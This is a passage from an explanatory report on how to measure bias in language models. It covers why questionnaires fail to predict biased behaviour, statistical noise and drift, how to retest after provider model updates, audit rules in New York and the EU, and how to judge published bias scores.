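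In the racism test, users who said they were white or Black asked which neighbourhoods to live in, and the model chose five from a list of 20. The researchers rated each neighbourhood by adding up seven standardised indicators, such as income and unemployment. The score was the average rating of the neighbourhoods recommended to white users minus the average for Black users. It ranged from 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

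For both sexism and racism, models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave in a more biased way. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score on the questionnaire but the highest of any model for its letters. A buyer who used the questionnaires to pick the least prejudiced model could have ended up with one of the most biased. Scores on the moral questionnaire had only weak positive or negative correlations with the advice that models gave on dilemmas. The researchers conclude that none of the three questionnaires has ecological validity for language models.

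### What noise and small samples can explain

A weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that two tests measure different things. Random errors in one test have nothing to do with random errors in the other, so they widen the spread of both sets of scores without adding to what the scores share. Classical test theory gives the size of this effect, known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

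If the true correlation between a bias test and biased behaviour is 0.6, and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.38. Even if the test and the behaviour reflected exactly the same bias, the observed correlation would be only 0.63.

A tester can reverse the formula, dividing 0.38 by 0.63 to recover 0.6. This correction works only if the reliabilities account for all the random variation in the scores. Reliabilities estimated from repeated runs with one wording, for example, leave out the errors caused by that wording.

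Attenuation can't explain the negative correlations between questionnaires and behaviour, because it moves a correlation towards zero without changing its sign. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how reliable the behaviour scores were from seed to seed. Scores averaged over five seeds had a reliability of about 0.8 for the letters and 0.99 for the housing advice.

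The small number of models is a bigger concern. With 17 independent models, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.78. The intervals around 0.43 and −0.37 also include zero. With 16 models, as in the comparison with behaviour, the interval excludes zero only if the correlation is stronger than about 0.5 in either direction. If the expected correlation were 0.38, as in the example above, a study of 17 models would detect it only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 52 independent models.

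The 17 models were not independent either. They belong to only five families, with four versions of Gemma 3 and five of Qwen, and Centaur is an adapted Llama model. If the models in each family were exact copies of one another, the study would have only five observations, and the interval around 0.47 would run from −0.70 to 0.96. The real uncertainty is somewhere between what five and 17 independent models would give. Desai and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole families of models to compute their intervals.

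Shared errors may also have raised the correlation between the sexism and racism scores. Both questionnaires ask mostly for agreement with blunt statements and list the answers in a fixed order. A model's tendency to pick options by position, or to reject anything that sounds offensive, would affect both scores. The correlation of 0.47 is therefore weaker evidence of validity than it looks.

### Why a questionnaire and behaviour might disagree

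The researchers suggest that direct questions trigger a model's safety training. Developers train models not to endorse statements like "Women are too easily offended", but a request for a reference letter contains no such statement to reject. The researchers also suspect that the fixed answer options play a part, since people mostly use these models to write free text.

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for the first explanation. On BBQ questions that didn't give enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when the researchers asked it to assign Julia and Ben to lead workshops on weddings and management, it tended to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one.

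They measured such associations with a word-sorting task based on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use on people. The model receives a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and writes "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

The score is 1 if every word follows the stereotype and 0 if the names are spread evenly over both kinds of word. Across eight models, the average score showed a stereotype on 19 of 21 topics. No model refused the task, whereas models refused about 20% of the questions that asked them to make decisions about people. This is consistent with the idea that safety training makes models respond to how sensitive a question looks.

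It is less clear that the word-sorting score predicts behaviour. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reports that the score predicted the models' decisions better than measures based on word vectors. However, the researchers designed the decisions to match the word lists. In one, the model suggests which of two preschoolers, one Black and one white, should draw "painful" and which "joyful". The word-sorting and decision tasks both make the model divide two things between two groups, so their agreement is better evidence of convergent validity than of ecological validity.

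Larger models also tended to have stronger word associations, but their decisions were not related to size. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a medical study, found a similar pattern, with average scores of 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Van der Wal and colleagues warned that a small model may score low only because it did not understand the task.

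The word-sorting score also depends on whether the model reasons first. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the task on 15 of the topics.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

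The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that drop. The Claude result is easier to interpret. Reasoning did not weaken associations with words unrelated to social groups, such as "cause", which people tend to use about bad events. Perhaps reasoning helps some models recognise a stereotype and avoid it. But Marcuzzi and colleagues found that reasoning mostly increased the measured bias when models had to choose between two people. The models and tasks were different, but a firm can't assume that a change that lowers one bias score will lower another.

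### Faults in the measure of behaviour

When a test score and a measure of behaviour disagree, the measure of behaviour may be flawed. The published list of communal words for the reference letters includes "him" and "her" but not "his", the male equivalent of the possessive "her". Suppose two 300-word letters are identical except for the name and pronouns, and each has ten other communal words. The woman's letter uses "her" ten times, while the man's uses "his" eight times and "him" twice. The program would count 20 communal words for the woman and 12 for the man, a ratio of 1.7. With the other four ratios at 1, the model would score 1.14 for a pair of letters that treat the two people identically. Some of the difference between models could therefore come from how often they use pronouns.

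The letters also used only two names, Kelly and Joseph, which limits what they can show about women and men in general.

The housing score seems to depend on what a model knows. Across the 14 models with published sizes, the score has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with size, compared with about 0.2 for the letters. A small model may not know which neighbourhoods of Chicago are wealthy, so it couldn't steer white users towards them even if it otherwise would. The researchers noticed that larger models within a family tended to give more biased housing advice and have lower racism scores on the questionnaire. If size correlates at 0.8 with biased advice and at −0.6 with the questionnaire score, those two measures would correlate at about −0.48 even with no other link between them.

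This might explain the negative correlation, but it doesn't make the questionnaire a valid test of biased behaviour. A Black user who follows a large model's advice still ends up with poorer neighbourhoods to choose from, and the questionnaire didn't detect that bias. If so, the result might not hold among models of similar size.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one behaviour for each construct. A questionnaire that fails to predict word choice in letters might still predict who gets an interview, but that would need to be tested. Using several tasks for each construct would show whether the problem lies in the questionnaire or the task.

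### Several biases, or several bad tests?

Defenders of bias tests can reply that we should expect low agreement if bias has several parts. A model might link women with nursing, write warmly about them and still recommend them for jobs as often as men. Tests of those three things would disagree, and all three could be valid. Desai and colleagues accept that their weak correlations may reflect the nature of bias and not poor measurement. They give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs that don't need to correlate.

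The reply is plausible, but testers could use it to explain away almost any result unless they say in advance what the parts are and which tests should agree. Once they do, the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Comparison | If bias has several parts | If the tests are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Two differently designed tests of the same part | They agree, after allowing for noise | They still disagree |
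| A test and behaviour that involves the same part | The test predicts the behaviour | It does not |
| Scores before and after training against one bias | Other tests of that part improve too | Only the test used in the training improves |

The first comparison gave mixed results. If personality traits are a distinct part of gender stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs should agree on them, and they agreed well (0.79). They should also agree on roles and behaviours for the same reason, but they agreed poorly (0.30).

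Desai and colleagues used a related method from psychology, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. If benchmarks measure gender bias and racial bias, two benchmarks' gender scores should correlate more strongly than one benchmark's gender and race scores. They found the opposite. General prejudice in models could explain a high correlation between gender and race scores within a benchmark, but it would also make gender scores from different benchmarks agree, and those agreed less. The design of the items seems to affect the scores more than the group the items mention.

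Morehouse and colleagues suggest dividing tests by how close they are to real use. Some measure associations between words, some require a decision in an artificial task, and some imitate real user requests. The researchers predict that tests at the same level will agree more with each other than with tests at other levels, partly because developers' safety training affects each level differently.

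Bommasani and Liang examined eight applications of debiasing methods to word vectors. All eight lowered the score on the measure that the method's inventors had used, but only one lowered it on Bommasani and Liang's own measure. This looks more like fitting the methods to a particular measure than removing one part of bias, though word vectors are much simpler than today's models.

The evidence suggests that bias has several parts and that many of the tests are poor. Neither supports using a score for one kind of bias as evidence about another. A firm worried about bias in choosing whom to interview should measure its assistant's interview recommendations, even if the assistant has an excellent score on a stereotype benchmark.

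If the firm has only one assistant, it can't correlate test scores with behaviour across models, but it can compare the gap in the test with the gap on real applications. It could take 1,600 of last year's applications, make a copy of each with the name and other signs of gender changed, and run both versions through the assistant with its usual settings. If the assistant treats the two versions differently about as often as in the earlier example, the standard error of the gap would be about 1 point. Suppose the real applications give a gap of 4 points and a test of the same size with invented applications gives 10. The difference of 6 points has a standard error of about 1.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The invented applications probably differ from real ones in some way that matters, such as having too many borderline candidates.

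The firm can also break both results down by type of job. If the test shows the largest gap for warehouse supervisors and the real applications show it for accountants, the test isn't a good guide to where the assistant is biased, even if the two overall gaps match.

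## Repeating the test after a model update

A firm can have a good test of its hiring assistant and still rely on an out-of-date score. In the earlier example, the gap was 10 points in March and 4 in June. If the firm uses the assistant exactly as before, the difference has three possible causes, which are listed in the table.

| Cause | What happened | What the two scores mean |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise | The same model made different random draws | Both estimate the same gap, and their average is a better estimate |
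| A change behind the same identifier | The provider altered the weights, filters, default settings or computers | Each describes the assistant on its own date |
| A successor | The provider withdrew the model and the assistant now runs on its replacement | They describe two different models |

A change in score after a model update shows that the test is unreliable only if the change comes from noise. If the update reduced the real gap from 10 points to 4, a test that gave 10 both times would be faulty because it missed the change.

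A real change in the assistant does affect validity. The March score is still a valid description of the assistant in March, but the firm can't use it to describe the assistant in June.

The standard errors give a first indication of whether noise could plausibly have caused the drop. With 100 pairs of applications, the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so a 6-point drop could easily be luck. With 1,600 pairs, a drop that size is unlikely to be luck. But a standard error from a single run can't include anything that varies only from day to day. To measure that variation, the tester has to repeat the test while the model is supposed to be the same.

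### One test on three dates

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same bias test on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18–19 October 2026. Each prompt told the model that it was an experienced venture capitalist and described a startup and its founder. The model decided whether to invest and, if so, how many euros to put in.

In the main comparison, the startup was always the same language-learning tool, and only the founder changed. Facchini used 36 names, three female and three male from each of six groups (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma). The founder had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, or at a less prestigious university in one of the same countries (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing every name with every university gave 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times per run, and all the runs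 together took 248,400 calls.

Only one of the four models in the 2025 test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier a year later. The table shows five of the nine effects that Facchini measured on GPT-4.1 as values of Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation.

| Effect on the amount invested | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
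|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

In September 2025, the premium for an elite university was €16,950, on an average investment of about €121,000. A year later, the premium had fallen to €12,966 and the preference for French names had disappeared.

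A joint test of all nine effects gave good evidence that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But no single effect changed significantly once Facchini clustered the results by name and corrected for testing nine effects, so it is unclear which effects changed.

This doesn't show that the individual effects were stable. Facchini calculated that a test this strict had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.23 in the elite effect or 0.34 in an effect of origin. The observed changes of 0.10 and 0.30 were both smaller. Adding names would have helped more than adding calls, because each group had only six names.

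Most of the fall in the elite effect came from the American universities. Harvard's advantage over Utah dropped from €29,269 to €17,629, while the British and Chinese gaps changed by less than €500. Facchini found this by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs confirming. If it holds, an auditor who had used only British universities would have concluded that the elite effect had not changed.

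It is unclear what OpenAI changed, if anything. The prompts were identical to the last character, so they can't be the cause. But in 2025 the software did not record which model had answered, and the only evidence that it was GPT-4.1 is the code that sent the requests. According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure changes a few times a year in ways that can affect a model's output, but the documentation lists no particular change to GPT-4.1 in that period.

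### How far scores move in five weeks

The October 2026 run repeated the same test after a short interval, and Facchini used it as a benchmark for noise. Five models answered under the same identifier in September and October.

| Model | Elite effect, Sept 2026 | Elite effect, Oct 2026 | Significant after clustering by name and correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | No |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 0.51 | 0.57 | No |
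| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | Yes |

For GPT-4.1, the elite effect changed about ten times as much over a year as over five weeks. That ratio overstates how far the year's change exceeds noise, because the five-week change happened to be tiny. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.036 for a change between two runs, so chance alone would typically move the effect by about 0.03. The change over the year was three or four times the noise.

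In the other models, the five elite effects moved by about 0.10 on average in five weeks, as much as GPT-4.1's did in a year. A tester who took the noise benchmark from one of those models could have reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-4.1, so every model needs its own replicates.

Retesting after a model update needs more than one replicate. Claude's elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the gap in euros almost doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000. The responses listed the same model name in both months, and Facchini used the same code and settings. Call times suggested a change on the provider's side during the October run, as the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the rest took 18. But with a single replicate, Facchini couldn't tell whether the rise was a lasting change or part of Claude's normal variation.

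GPT-5.6 Sol's results may even vary within a run. Its elite effect in September was 0.27 in the first half of the calls and 0.42 in the second, although that difference was not statistically significant after correction either. If a tester runs one model in the morning and another in the afternoon, this kind of variation could look like a difference between the models.

### When a successor takes over

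The other three models from 2025 were no longer available in the same way. DeepSeek-V3.1 was not on the service Facchini had used, Mistral had retired Mistral Large (2411), and Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash. Facchini compared each of the four original models with its successor from the same provider, and the overall pattern of effects differed significantly in every pair.

The two DeepSeek models show how an old test can miss a bias that has moved, in this case from the amount invested to the decision to fund. The first model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it invested, gave them €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 percentage points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts funded founders received would have reported a large improvement. But if rejected founders are counted as receiving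 nothing, the gap more than doubled, from €31,421 to €75,055.

People can show the same pattern. Facchini cites a study of ride-sharing platforms that changed what drivers saw about a passenger before they accepted a request. Discrimination disappeared from the acceptances and appeared in later cancellations.

Between the Mistral model and its successor, the elite effect rose from 0.23 to 0.51 in Cohen's d, but the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691. Cohen's d rose because it divides the gap by the standard deviation of the investments, which had dropped from €106,000 to €39,000. A retest should report the gap in its original units as well as in Cohen's d.

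Only OpenAI's two models ran on the same day. In the other comparisons, the models ran a year apart, so any difference could reflect the time gap as well as the change of model. This hardly matters to a firm that wants to know whether its old result still holds, but it matters a lot for a claim that the new model's training caused the difference.

Facchini concludes that a whole class of models can share a bias, although the evidence for it comes from testing one model on one date. The elite effect was positive in all 16 runs with the language-learning tool, and in 35 of 36 combinations when six models judged six different startups. Facchini therefore suggests auditing classes of models, so that the evidence still applies when a provider replaces one of them.

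That could work for the direction of an effect, but a firm would not learn the size of the effect in the model it uses. Facchini also chose elite education partly because the effect was large and common to all the models. Elite education isn't a protected attribute, and an investor might defend the preference on economic grounds. The effect of French names, which is closer to what discrimination law covers, disappeared in GPT-4.1 within a year. The models also favoured women in all 16 runs, by between 0.07 and 0.54. The theory came after the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can't be used to test it independently.

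A newer model isn't necessarily less biased. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked 12 models to invent 10,000 people each, then measured how strongly those people's names, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were associated with their social class, education, occupation and interests. A score of 0 means no association, and anything above 1 counts as very strong. The table covers five generations of OpenAI models.

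| Model | Average of all 16 associations | Average of the four involving gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The overall average fell until GPT-4o and then rose again. The drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o was small and not significant, and all four gender associations became stronger even though the average fell. A firm concerned about gender would have been wrong to switch to GPT-4o because of its lower average. An association isn't automatically unfair, but these results show that a model's successor won't necessarily score the same or better.

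### Reactions to details that should not matter

An update can change how a model responds to almost anything, including details irrelevant to the task. If the gender gap falls by 4 points after an update, the drop could be part of this general change and have nothing to do with gender.

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, developed a way to allow for it. They asked language models whether social-media posts were true and varied the poster's profile, to see whether training made models more doubtful of people with lower-status jobs. The profiles also included a favourite colour, star sign, season and pet. The researchers split the possible values of these details into two halves in twelve different ways, and measured how much training changed the gap between the halves. Then they computed

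drift variance = average of (change)² − average of (standard error)²

and set it to zero if the result was negative. The subtraction removes the movement that sampling noise would produce anyway. A change in the effect of a poster's job counted only if zero lay outside

change ± 1.96 × √(standard error² + drift variance)

In OLMo-2 32B, an open model, training raised doubt about posters with lower-status jobs by 0.023 on the researchers' scale, which is less than one percentage point. The drift floor widened the 95% interval for this estimate, which runs from 0.002 to 0.044 instead of roughly 0.006 to 0.040. In one of the researchers' experiments, the reaction to a favourite-colour emoji moved by as much as 0.029.

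AlDahoul and Zaki compared versions of a model from before and after a stage of training. They did not test updates to commercial models, but the formula can be applied to any two versions of a model. To estimate drift, a firm could add irrelevant details, such as hobbies and birth months, to its test applications. Suppose the gender gap falls by 4 points after an update, with a squared standard error of 2. The ordinary interval for the change is −6.8 to −1.2. If the squared changes for the irrelevant details average 5 and their squared standard errors average 2, the drift variance is 3. The interval then widens to −8.4 to 0.4, which includes zero, so the fall could be ordinary drift.

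Whether to include the floor depends on the claim. A firm that wants to describe its present assistant should leave the floor out, because drift is a real change in the model's behavior and applicants experience the new gap whatever caused it. If the provider says that the update reduced gender bias in particular, the calculation should include the floor, because a model that reacts differently to birth months may react differently to names for equally arbitrary reasons.

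AlDahoul and Zaki also used a positive control, a difference that the model should react to. A sound model should be more doubtful of someone if fact-checkers had rated that person's earlier posts false. Five of the 11 models they tested failed this check or one of two others. A retest of the hiring assistant needs a similar control, such as an application from someone who clearly lacks the qualifications. If the updated assistant recommends that person too, it may be approving everyone, and a gap of zero would not be evidence of fairness.

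### Comparing the old and new models directly

The best way to measure the effect of an update is to give both versions the same applications at about the same time. The variation that both versions share then cancels out, as it does in the before-and-after tests of debiasing methods.

In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated audits of updated models alongside the unchanged originals to examine how often comparing the two leads to the right conclusion. The statistical problems they found also apply to language models, but the error rates may not, because the simulated models were logistic regressions, which are far simpler.

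Ignoring the direction of the gap can make an increase in bias look smaller than it is. Suppose the original model approves 50% of both groups, and the updated one approves 50% of one group and 55% of the other. The gap has grown from 0 to 5 points. But if the tester drops the minus signs, chance differences look like bias, as they did for the earlier model that chose by flipping a coin. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the measured gap for the original model averages about 2 points, so the measured increase averages about 3 points instead of 5.

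More data of the same kind can make this worse. In the simulation, averaging over ten periods narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the wrong value. Only 12% of the 95% intervals from one standard method contained the true increase. Keeping the sign of the difference avoids the problem, because chance differences in opposite directions then cancel. For the hiring assistant, the tester should subtract the women's result from the men's for each version, then compare the two differences.

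Ceross and Zhu also recommend choosing a decision margin before seeing the results. With a margin of 2 points, the firm would report a reduction only if the whole interval for the change lay below −2, and an increase only if it lay above 2. If the interval lay between −2 and 2, the firm would conclude that any change is too small to matter. In all other cases the comparison would be inconclusive, including the example with the interval from −8.4 to 0.4, even though the best estimate there is a fall of 4 points.

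A firm should also fix its statistical method in advance. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, switching from one common way of building an interval to another raised correct conclusions from 78 to 376 and wrong ones from 3 to 43. Of those 43, 13 were findings of a reduction that had not happened. Both methods used the same data and produced equally wide intervals. A firm that tried both and kept the one that gave a clear answer would be choosing the one that made more mistakes.

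The gap between groups may shrink after an update without either group benefiting. If the old assistant recommended 73% of men and 63% of women, and the new one recommends 65% and 61%, the gap has fallen from 10 points to 4, but both groups are worse off. Reports should therefore give both groups' rates.

The mix of cases can also change the result. Ceross and Zhu compared updated and frozen models on US census records, measuring the racial gap in how often the models wrongly gave a positive prediction. Updating narrowed the gap by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when the same predictions were weighted by the number of people each record represented. A firm should therefore decide beforehand how much weight each type of job gets in its average.

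Direct comparisons are possible only while both versions are available. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave users three months' notice that it would shut down the GPT-4.1 snapshot on 14 January 2027. Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. A firm that has lost access to the old model can only compare new answers with saved ones, and can't separate the effect of the model from anything else that changed in the meantime.

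### How long an audit stays valid

Some laws limit how long a bias audit remains valid. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless it was audited for bias within the year before its use. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, adds that employers must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department set enforcement to begin on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

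The one-year condition depends on the date of the audit, not on whether the model has since changed or been withdrawn. If an employer had audited tools built on Facchini's four original models on 14 September 2025, the audits would have been recent enough until September 2026. But by 1 June, three of the models were no longer available on the services Facchini used. The fourth kept its name, but its pattern of effects had changed by the end of the year.

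A shorter fixed period would not solve this. Claude's score moved substantially in five weeks, while three other models showed no clear change in the same time. Quarterly audits would be too slow for Claude and mostly unnecessary for the other three. A yearly limit is a useful backstop for catching changes that nobody noticed, but it doesn't guarantee that the result holds for a year.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on continuous monitoring. Facchini, like Ceross and Zhu, cites Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after they go on the market. Ceross and Zhu also cite Article 9(2), on managing risks throughout a system's life. Continuous monitoring fits the evidence better than a fixed period does.

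These duties don't apply to hiring tools yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

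The company that sells a hiring system must monitor it, but the firm that supplies the language model inside it decides when that model changes. As Facchini reads the Act, it sets no notice period for such changes. Facchini coded 43 passages from the public documents of six providers and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. The providers' stated notice periods ranged from nothing to six months. In the two cases where promises could be compared with practice, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months' notice and given three. One person did the coding, with a language model's help, and large customers may have private contracts with better terms.

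### A retest procedure

A firm can't control when its provider changes the model, but it can prepare by taking the following steps, which are based on the evidence above.

1. Freeze the test. Save the exact text of every prompt, the settings and the rule for reading the answers. The choice of startup alone changed the elite effect by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 in most of the models Facchini tested, so new items could easily hide the effect of an update or imitate one.
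2. Log the version. Record the identifier requested, the name of the model that replied, any fingerprint that the provider returns and the time. Use a dated version of the model where the provider offers one. Claude's results changed while the name in its responses stayed the same, so a matching name doesn't prove that nothing happened.
3. Measure the noise. Repeat the full test several times in the first few weeks, at different times of day, while there is no sign of an update.
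4. Fix the margin, the method and the weights before any retest.
5. When the provider announces a successor, run both versions on the same applications. Alternate the calls between them, so that a busy hour on the provider's computers affects both.
6. Check every stage of the decision, including who gets rejected, and report each group's rate next to the gap.

Testers can't always keep the settings the same. In Facchini's test, Claude did not accept a temperature setting, and reasoning could not be turned off in the newer Gemini models. Testing each version with the product's own settings still shows how the product behaves, but not how much of a change is due to the model itself.

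The test also needs a fixed rule for handling unreadable answers. Facchini's software initially failed to read 251 responses. In Claude's October runs, these failures were almost three times as common for founders from minority groups (0.73% against 0.27%). Discarding those answers would have biased the comparison, so Facchini recovered them by searching each one for its last valid decision.

If a judge scores the answers, it may have changed as well. The firm should keep the old answers and have the current judge score both the old and new ones. Otherwise, if the judge has become stricter, the assistant could appear to have become more biased even if it hasn't.

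Several events should trigger a retest:

- a notice that the provider will retire or redirect the model
- a new model name or fingerprint in the responses
- an announced change to filters or default settings
- any change the firm makes to its own instructions
- an unexplained shift in the assistant's overall behaviour

The last one is easy to watch for, because noticing that a model has changed takes far less data than measuring how its bias has changed. GPT-4.1's average investment fell by 4.7% in the year between Facchini's first two tests. Based on the published figures, that drop is about eight standard errors if every call counts as independent, while the change in the elite effect was less than three. The firm could send the same few hundred applications every week and track the share that the assistant recommends. If that share moves more than it did in the first few weeks, the firm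 should run the full test again.

An unchanged overall share of people recommended is weaker evidence, because the assistant could recommend fewer women and more men while the total stays the same. The firm therefore still needs to run a full test at regular intervals.

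## Reporting a bias result and judging someone else's

A firm that buys a hiring assistant often gets a bias score from the supplier rather than running the test itself. The firm has to decide from the supplier's report whether to believe the score, and published reports often leave out information it needs to make that decision.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, counted how often. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models, and had 29 experts record how each paper defined and defended its benchmark. (This is the review that *The Benchmark Trap* cites.)

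| What the paper gave | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| A definition that most researchers would accept | 41% |
| Evidence or an argument that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| An uncertainty estimate or a statistical test | 16% |

Twelve percent of the benchmarks use only items from datasets that happened to be available, which makes it hard to say what those items represent.

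These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, so the rates for bias tests may be different. They are also approximate. Pairs of reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their average kappa was 0.52, which on a yes-or-no question would mean they agreed about three times in four. The 16% figure is probably the most reliable, since it is easier to see whether a paper has error bars than whether its definition is contested.

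Earlier sections have covered most of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations, such as defining the construct and reporting uncertainty. Bias testers can easily overlook the recommendation to check for contamination, which happens when a model has been trained on the test items. A model trained on BBQ's questions may have learned that "can't be determined" is usually a safe answer, and still stereotype people in new questions. A tester can keep some items private and compare the model's scores on the private and public items. Bean and colleagues also suggest publishing their checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every step skipped. A buyer could ask a supplier for the completed checklist.

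### Official guidance

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to give a confidence interval or standard error and to limit their claims to what the benchmark covers. In early December 2026, NIST's AI centre listed no final version in its latest news.

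Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be required rather than optional, and that reports should show how much each item's result varies between runs. In a bias test, an average wouldn't distinguish two hiring assistants that each reject 5% of well-qualified women, even if one rejects the same women every time and the other rejects different women in each run. A firm using the first can look for what the rejected women's applications have in common, but with the second there may be no such pattern to find.

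In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organizations objected that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. The alliance had tried the draft on models that recommend homes to buyers. It reported that the most consequential decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure, and that a well-run test could still miss the most important harms. The organizations want tests in areas such as housing and employment to cover both unequal treatment of identical cases and unequal outcomes across groups.

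The most practical official advice is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It tells evaluators to define the construct, run several trials per item, check model judges against human labels, and keep full logs with the model version, provider and settings. It doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Bias tests are of this kind, so the guidance does not strictly apply to them.

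Most of the advice on measuring abilities also applies to bias tests, but adjusting the prompt needs care. Evaluators who measure an ability often adjust the prompt until the model does its best. A supplier who adjusts the prompt until the bias gap shrinks may only have found one that suits those test items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends adjusting prompts on one set of items and reporting results on another that nobody looked at in the meantime. A supplier should do this for bias tests too, report how many prompts it tried, and ship the assistant with the prompt that produced the reported results.

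A report should also state whether its interval covers only the items in the test or the wider population of similar items. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, shows that the choice can change a conclusion. In data from 22 models, some pairs differed significantly on the test's own items but not across the wider population.

European standards bodies are working on a standard about bias. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes it as a harmonised standard, meaning one written to support the law. The English draft is dated November 2026. According to the abstract in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the standard covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If that wording survives, part of the assessment will depend on the firm's own written definition of bias.

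### Faults in the scoring program

A report can follow all this advice and still be wrong because of a programming error. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) edited items from five safety benchmarks to test whether the scores of two small open models changed only when they should. They found seven bugs in their own software, several of which had produced believable numbers.

Mistral 7B scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs because the program had marked the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer, and the model chose that sentence almost every time. The score looks like near-perfect fairness to a reader who doesn't know which sentence counted as correct.

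Another fault made BBQ look more stable than anyone had shown it to be. The researchers changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring program built its own prompts and ignored the change. The model received the same text as before, so its answers could not show whether the labels mattered. A third fault appeared while the researchers were repairing an earlier one. The new program searched for the model's answer among the model's 50 most probable tokens, usually failed to find it, and used a default label instead. As a result, the measured effect of rewording the items was exactly zero.

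One result was ambiguous even though the software worked. When the researchers swapped the groups in BBQ items, Qwen 2.5 7B's score didn't change at all, as expected of a fair model. But its accuracy was 34% on questions with three options, about the same as guessing. Li and colleagues point out that the score alone can't distinguish a fair model from a broken test. The low accuracy makes fairness an unlikely explanation, though, and one of their six proposed checks would reject the result because the model did not clearly beat guessing. If a program extracts answers from free text, another check requires it to read at least 95% of them.

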